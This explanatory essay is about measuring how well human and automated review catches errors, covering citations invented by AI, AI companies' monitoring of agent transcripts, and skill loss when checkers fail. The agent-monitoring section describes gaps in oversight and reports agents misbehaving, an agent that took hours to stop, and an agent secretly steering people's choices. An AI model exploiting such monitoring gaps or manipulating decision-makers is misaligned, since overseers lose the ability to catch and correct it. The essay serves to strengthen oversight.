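Two auditors, Ana and Ben, separately check the same large sample. Ana finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, or 60%. If he is just as likely to find an error that Ana missed, then his 24 errors are 60% of the total:

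total errors ≈ (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 36 different errors, so about 4 are still undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With counts this small the estimate is rough, and the total number of errors could easily be 37 or 45.

Someone has to confirm that each reported error is real. If 6 of the errors that only Ana reported turn out to be correct code, her count falls to 24 and the estimated total falls to 32.

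A more serious problem arises if Ana and Ben use the same AI. Suppose the sample contains 100 errors, and an AI reviewer has left comments on 40 of them. Ana and Ben look only where there are comments. Ana finds 30 of those 40 errors (75%) and Ben finds 24 (60%), with 18 in common. The formula gives 40 again, because it has estimated only the number of errors that the AI pointed out. It would give the same answer if the sample contained 1,000 errors.

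People who share no tools can also produce an estimate that is too low, because both will find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. (If they divide the work, with Ana concentrating on dates and Ben on currencies, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.) The best remedy is to make the two checks as different as possible. Suppose Ben works from the specification without the AI's comments, is equally likely to find any of the 100 errors, and finds 60. About 18 of those will be among Ana's 30. The estimate is then 30 × 60 ÷ 18, or 100, even though Ana still depended on the AI.

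Gan and Gan warn about the same kind of dependence, in which a human reviewer and a second AI model rely on the same incorrect reference material. In an extreme example described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a lawyer in a New York trademark case put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. Looking up the cases once in a legal database would have been a better check than the three AI reviews.

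### Citations to works that don't exist

Invented citations are useful for studying review because checking them takes no judgement. Anyone can search for the title, and the search will normally show that the work doesn't exist. When an invented citation appears in a court filing or a published paper, we can be fairly sure that either nobody looked it up or somebody did and ignored the result.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about material invented by AI. The list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, the later figure coming from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It mostly includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that no one noticed. It also can't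 show how common the problem is without a count of all filings written with AI. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so in many of them there was no lawyer to do the checking.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that this was largely because AI models and tools had improved. If so, the fall is weak evidence that people check more than they used to, because there may be fewer fakes to catch.

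Judges can fail at this too. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose order cited a decision that didn't exist and quoted invented passages of the law in dispute. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool, and that the judge's court said the draft should never have entered the record. An order normally comes after everyone else has had a chance to check, so an appeal may be the only way left to correct it.

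Scientific papers give better numbers, because researchers can check references by the million. A team at Columbia University looked for invented references in 2.5 million biomedical papers and, later, in 500,000 papers in science and engineering. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) and Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) give the share of papers with at least one:

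| | 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Science and engineering papers | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 435 |

Few authors or journals had corrected the problem. When the team did its science and engineering audit, journals had retracted 2 of the 619 affected papers.

These rates are probably too low. In the biomedical audit, 91% of the references that the Columbia team's software flagged were really invented, but the researchers didn't estimate how many invented references it missed, as the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* acknowledges. The software found 4,046 invented references in just over three years of papers from PubMed Central. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and estimated 8,140 for the same archive in August 2025 alone. One likely reason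 for the gap is that the Columbia software started from each reference's identifier, such as a PubMed number (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*), so it could easily miss an invented reference without one.

Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references and measured how much the number they couldn't find had risen since people began writing with AI. From this increase, they estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 across PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before journal review). The method can estimate how many invented references get past each stage of checking, but it can't identify which ones are invented, since some missing titles belong to real but obscure works. About 79% of the invented references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators.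 Among biology preprints that journals later published, about 85% of the invented references were still in the published version.

The two figures come from different servers and different fields, so we can't multiply them to conclude that 67% get past both stages. The arXiv figure also isn't much of a criticism of its moderators, since nobody asks them to check reference lists. They removed some invented references only because the papers they rejected for other reasons tended to contain more of them.

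Conference reviewers have more time with each paper, but they let some through too. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, studied 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fake, all four would miss it only about 6% of the time. But reviewers aren't independent if they all assume that checking references is the authors' job. We can't work out a catch rate from these 100 citations, because nobody counted the fakes that reviewers stopped. Reviewers who missed a fake citation may also have checked the mathematics and experiments carefully.

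Invented citations may not remain a useful sign that nobody checked a document. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by the journal *Nature*, that found the newest models almost never cite sources that don't exist. The absence of invented citations in a brief or paper is therefore no evidence that a person checked it. To find out whether people read their sources, an auditor will have to look for subtler errors, such as a real case that doesn't support the argument.

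### Fifty transcripts a week

Coverage is lowest inside the AI companies, where agents now do much of the research and programming. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research collected what the companies have disclosed about who checks this work. They concluded that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity and automated monitors handle nearly all the rest.

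At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' coding sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, and people review about 50 of those after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so a person reviews about one in every one or two million. These figures count only reviews by safety staff, not by engineers reading the code their own agents wrote. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

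Such a tiny share can be enough. Suppose agents seriously misbehave in 20 transcripts in one week. If the monitors and filters include all 20 in the 50 that people read, coverage of the cases that matter is 100%. If they include only 2, people will miss the other 18 however carefully they read.

Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these is closer to the truth. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work, but no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo might benefit if such tests became compulsory, since it runs them, but the companies' own statements support its point that this evidence is missing.

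Pistillo and colleagues would use planted flaws to measure "end-to-end detection", the share of all planted flaws, including those in work that no monitor covers, that monitors and human reviewers together catch. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. The monitors flag 150, the filters pass 60 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 45. The reviewers caught 75% of the flaws they saw, but the whole process caught only 22.5% of those planted. The company would improve detection most by fixing its filters, which discarded 90 flaws that the monitors had already found.

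They would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the decision-makers reject. They cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. To judge how much the agents swayed people, we would need to know how often they pick the same options without an agent.

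### How long errors last

A reviewer who recognises a problem may still be too late to prevent the harm. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest measuring three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. Nearly 90% of the time passed after the review began, so a company that reported only how quickly its staff respond to flags would have appeared to respond quickly despite the long delay.

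Average review times can mislead because they leave out flags that nobody reviews. Anthropic says it almost always reviews transcripts within a week, but that can describe only the 50 or so transcripts a week that people review. A company should also report how many flags are still waiting and how many it closed without a person looking at them. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a single incident could produce 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

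For ordinary mistakes, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a history of defects in research that AI helped to produce. For a random sample of outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, a company would record whether a person reviewed each one and how much AI helped with the review. It would also record any defects, their severity, and whether someone found them during review, between review and use, or after the output was in use.

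Suppose people have found 100 defects in the subscription company's January changes, 55 of them during review, 25 in later tests and 20 after release. The reviewers caught at most 55%, because any undiscovered defects would lower the figure. Recent months will look better than they were, since people have had less time to find defects in November's changes. The company can correct for this by counting only defects found no later than, say, 60 days after approval.

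Comparing changes that people reviewed with changes that nobody did can mislead. Companies tend to review their riskiest work, so the reviewed changes may contain more defects even if the review is good. Leaving a random selection of low-risk changes unreviewed would allow a fair comparison. Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take more effort than the others they propose for tracking oversight, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis and because tests designed around human mistakes may miss the kinds that AI makes.

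### Catching errors when the AI is off

An AI aid may catch some of the problems in a review process, and the company needs to know how many its people would catch if that aid failed. Reviewers may get worse at catching problems themselves without anyone noticing, because they seldom work unaided.

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Gan and Gan cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at several medical centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (the adenoma detection rate) fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

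That is a fall of about a fifth, which is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill, because nobody assigned the AI at random. Gan and Gan point out that the doctors may have put in less effort in the later procedures or had different patients. For example, if doctors kept the AI for the patients most likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in the other patients without getting any worse. The detection rate also doesn't show how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so it isn't a catch rate.

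Gan and Gan built a model of how such a decline could happen even in a well-run organisation. Practice and training cost money, and staff lose skill without them. While an automated checker catches nearly everything, extra human skill prevents few additional errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. They simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods into the failure |
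|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice, and its staff catch barely a fifth of errors on the day the checker fails. This may still be a reasonable decision, because over the long run, including failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During failures, though, it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%, which would matter a great deal if the worst errors also occur then.

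These numbers come from assumptions, so they show that the effect is possible but don't measure its size in any real workplace. Under some conditions in the model, a better checker makes human skill more valuable instead. Organisations can also reduce the damage by holding back doubtful work while the checker is down. If the staff with the best checker accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure.

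Promising to retrain people once the checker fails is a weak safeguard, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. They need to start about 37% above the minimum skill level to stay above it until then (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

To find out whether this is happening, Gan and Gan suggest repeating their tests with and without the checker over time, and recording how much practice and training people get in between. The organisation should also test the checker alone, since it may get worse unnoticed when the work changes. To show that the tool causes a decline, they propose introducing it to teams in a random order. Researchers could then compare teams that have the tool with teams that don't have it yet on the same date, which would separate its effect from other changes over time. Randomly assigning extra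 training as well would show whether practice can prevent the decline.

Some industries require unaided practice. Operators of American nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. In aviation, the US regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so. The subscription company could avoid that mistake by having developers review a random one in 20 changes without the AI reviewer's comments and logging each review. It could plant a few errors among these changes, then show developers the AI's comments before the changes are released so that the practice doesn't let more errors through.
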